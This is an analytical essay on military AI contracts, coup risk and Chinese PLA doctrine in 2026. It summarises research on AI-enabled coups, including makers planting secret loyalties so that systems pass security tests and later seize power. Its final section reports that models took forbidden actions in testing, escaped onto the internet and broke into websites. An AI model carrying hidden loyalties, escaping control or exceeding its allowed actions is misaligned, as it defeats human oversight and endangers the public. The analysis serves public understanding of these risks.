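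OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims stronger protections than Anthropic had, including a ban on directing autonomous weapons. But the contract applies this ban only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which an officer can exercise hours before the weapon fires. A weapon that has passed the Pentagon's review might therefore fall outside the ban.

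OpenAI replies that the contract applies the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government later changes them. The wording OpenAI published supports this for testing, because it cites the 2023 directive by date. The sentence on human control gives no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is current.

The technical limits look firmer. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which cloud-only deployment rules out. That is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its link, but the coastal command's planner could run in a distant datacentre. The contract also bars the AI from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only where law or policy already requires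 human approval, and no such rule clearly covers moving two batteries south.

OpenAI could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke it, but it would risk the same treatment as Anthropic, and during a war it would have to cut off the system defending the port. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he runs a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business.

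The January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract by early July, so other suppliers face the same demand. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, so a single supplier can keep only its own model out of a use, and only for as long as its contract lasts. OpenAI seems to accept this. It now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

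Suppliers have more power once a military depends on them. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, "The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). In September, more than six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still only "poised" to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and its forces had used Claude against Iran in the meantime. A government that let one company's AI run a campaign would find it much harder to leave, so a cautious leader would want a second supplier ready before the war began.

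### An army that might obey somebody else

A leader who rejects a company's open veto should worry even more about a hidden one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

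They describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal only to that leader. The makers of an AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its help with strategy, hacking and weapons.

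If a coup plotter needs 50 officers and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. But 50 copies of the same AI would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance could be close to 90%. Officers' choices aren't fully independent, because they watch what the others do, but the plotter still has to worry about each of them.

An AI-run force could turn on a ruler all at once. It could do so on orders from its maker or from a faction that had stolen the ruler's passwords, or without orders if the AI was misaligned. Vladimir Putin faced a human version of the first danger in June 2023, when the Wagner company, which he had relied on in Ukraine, marched on Moscow under its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin.

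Rulers who fear coups have often accepted a weaker army if it was less likely to overthrow them. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein promoted loyalists, restricted training and made officers wait for permission from Baghdad, even while Iraq was fighting Iran. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these rules for some of his best units, which then fought much better. The fear of losing a war can therefore outweigh a fear of coups that has restrained a ruler for years. A ruler like Saddam might refuse to give an AI authority in peacetime and then grant it when the front began to collapse, leaving very little time to test the AI.

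### An army that never refuses

The opposite argument starts from the same 50 officers. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd may find that human soldiers refuse, so machines that never refuse would be very attractive to him. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, and other units carried out the crackdown. A machine army would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to.

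Elected leaders dislike refusals too. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly and five other Democrats in Congress released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and Trump accused them of seditious behaviour. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon likewise treats a model that refuses as a danger to soldiers' lives.

A machine that obeys every order is a risk to a ruler because it will also obey whoever replaces him. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, and several suppliers for critical systems. These safeguards should appeal to a leader who fears plotters but not to one who is planning to seize power himself, so a leader's attitude to them is fairly informative about his intentions.

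American law may now discourage AI makers from training their models to refuse coup orders. A maker that did so would be limiting in advance what the military could do with its model, and the appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to treat that kind of limit as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could reply that it asks only for lawful uses, which don't include coups. But the model would then have to judge what was lawful during a crisis, and officials would have to accept that it would occasionally refuse a lawful order.

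### The Party and the machine commander

Both arguments apply strongly to China. The Communist Party insists on "absolute leadership" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Party rather than to the state. Political commissars share authority with commanders to keep the army loyal. A commissar can watch a colonel, question his friends and block his promotion, but has no comparable way to check a trained model's loyalty.

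In June 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the PLA's Joint Operations College had built an AI commander and given it supreme authority over virtual forces in computer wargames. The researchers kept it in the laboratory. According to the newspaper, China does not allow an AI to lead real forces, because the Communist Party must control the military.

Chinese military writers have other doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, a Washington research centre, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the experts worried that the PLA lacked good data and secure networks, that its AI would not be trustworthy enough, and that AI could escalate a crisis. They were writing more for one another than for foreigners, so they had less reason to exaggerate their caution.

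Others have been much more eager. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania quotes Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who expected war to become too fast for the human brain and thought commanders would have to give machines most of the decisions. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen reports a speech by Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, who said that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". Zeng, who had a commercial interest in selling weapons, expected autonomous weapons to be common by 2025. His forecast was early, since most drones at the front in Ukraine still had a human pilot at the end of that year.

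The PLA's low opinion of its own officers is a more serious reason why China might be eager to give AI operational authority. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, has collected complaints from Chinese military newspapers about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979. A general staff that doubts its officers this much has less to lose by relying on AI.

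Xi Jinping has reasons to doubt his generals' loyalty. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Xi might see an AI as more obedient than his generals, but he would also have to trust the engineers who trained it and the officials who held its passwords.

I think Beijing will most likely use AI to take authority away from its colonels while formally keeping that authority at the top. An AI could send detailed orders from Beijing to every battery on the coast, which the Party could present as tighter control rather than delegation. But if Xi's staff couldn't tell whether the AI's plan was good, the AI would have most of the operational authority anyway. We can't determine from the published writings what Beijing will do, because they are written by officers and engineers, and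 the decision is Xi's.

### After the summer of 2026

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that models had taken unexpected or forbidden actions during testing, and that some had got onto the internet and broken into websites. Dima (2026), relaying AFP in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* ("Anthropic's risky bet in the middle of the global race for AI"), writes that the consequences were not major.

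These incidents seem to have changed the companies more than the armed forces. Anthropic is adding six weeks of safety work to each new model until January and has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, though Amodei says no incident at his company prompted this. In September, the Pentagon sped up weapons approvals, announced the new command and moved its classified work between suppliers. It had excluded Anthropic in March, before the incidents, over a dispute about contract terms. According to KJZZ, by 22 October the Pentagon had not acted on the AI oversight recommendations that the Government Accountability Office had published only eight days earlier.

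The clearest diplomatic response to the summer's incidents is the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent's November statement about human involvement in major military operations might also be partly a response to them, but Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks on AI in May, before the incidents. The Pentagon could still tighten its rules in the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09.

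Leaders could also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. If an AI breaks out of a test and into a company's network, they could decide to keep it away from missiles because it is hard to control, or to get it before the enemy does because it is evidently good at breaking into networks. In 2003 the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without permission only after two shootdowns had killed three allied airmen. Incidents in company tests, with no deaths and no lost battle, put much less pressure on a defence minister to restrict an AI's authority.
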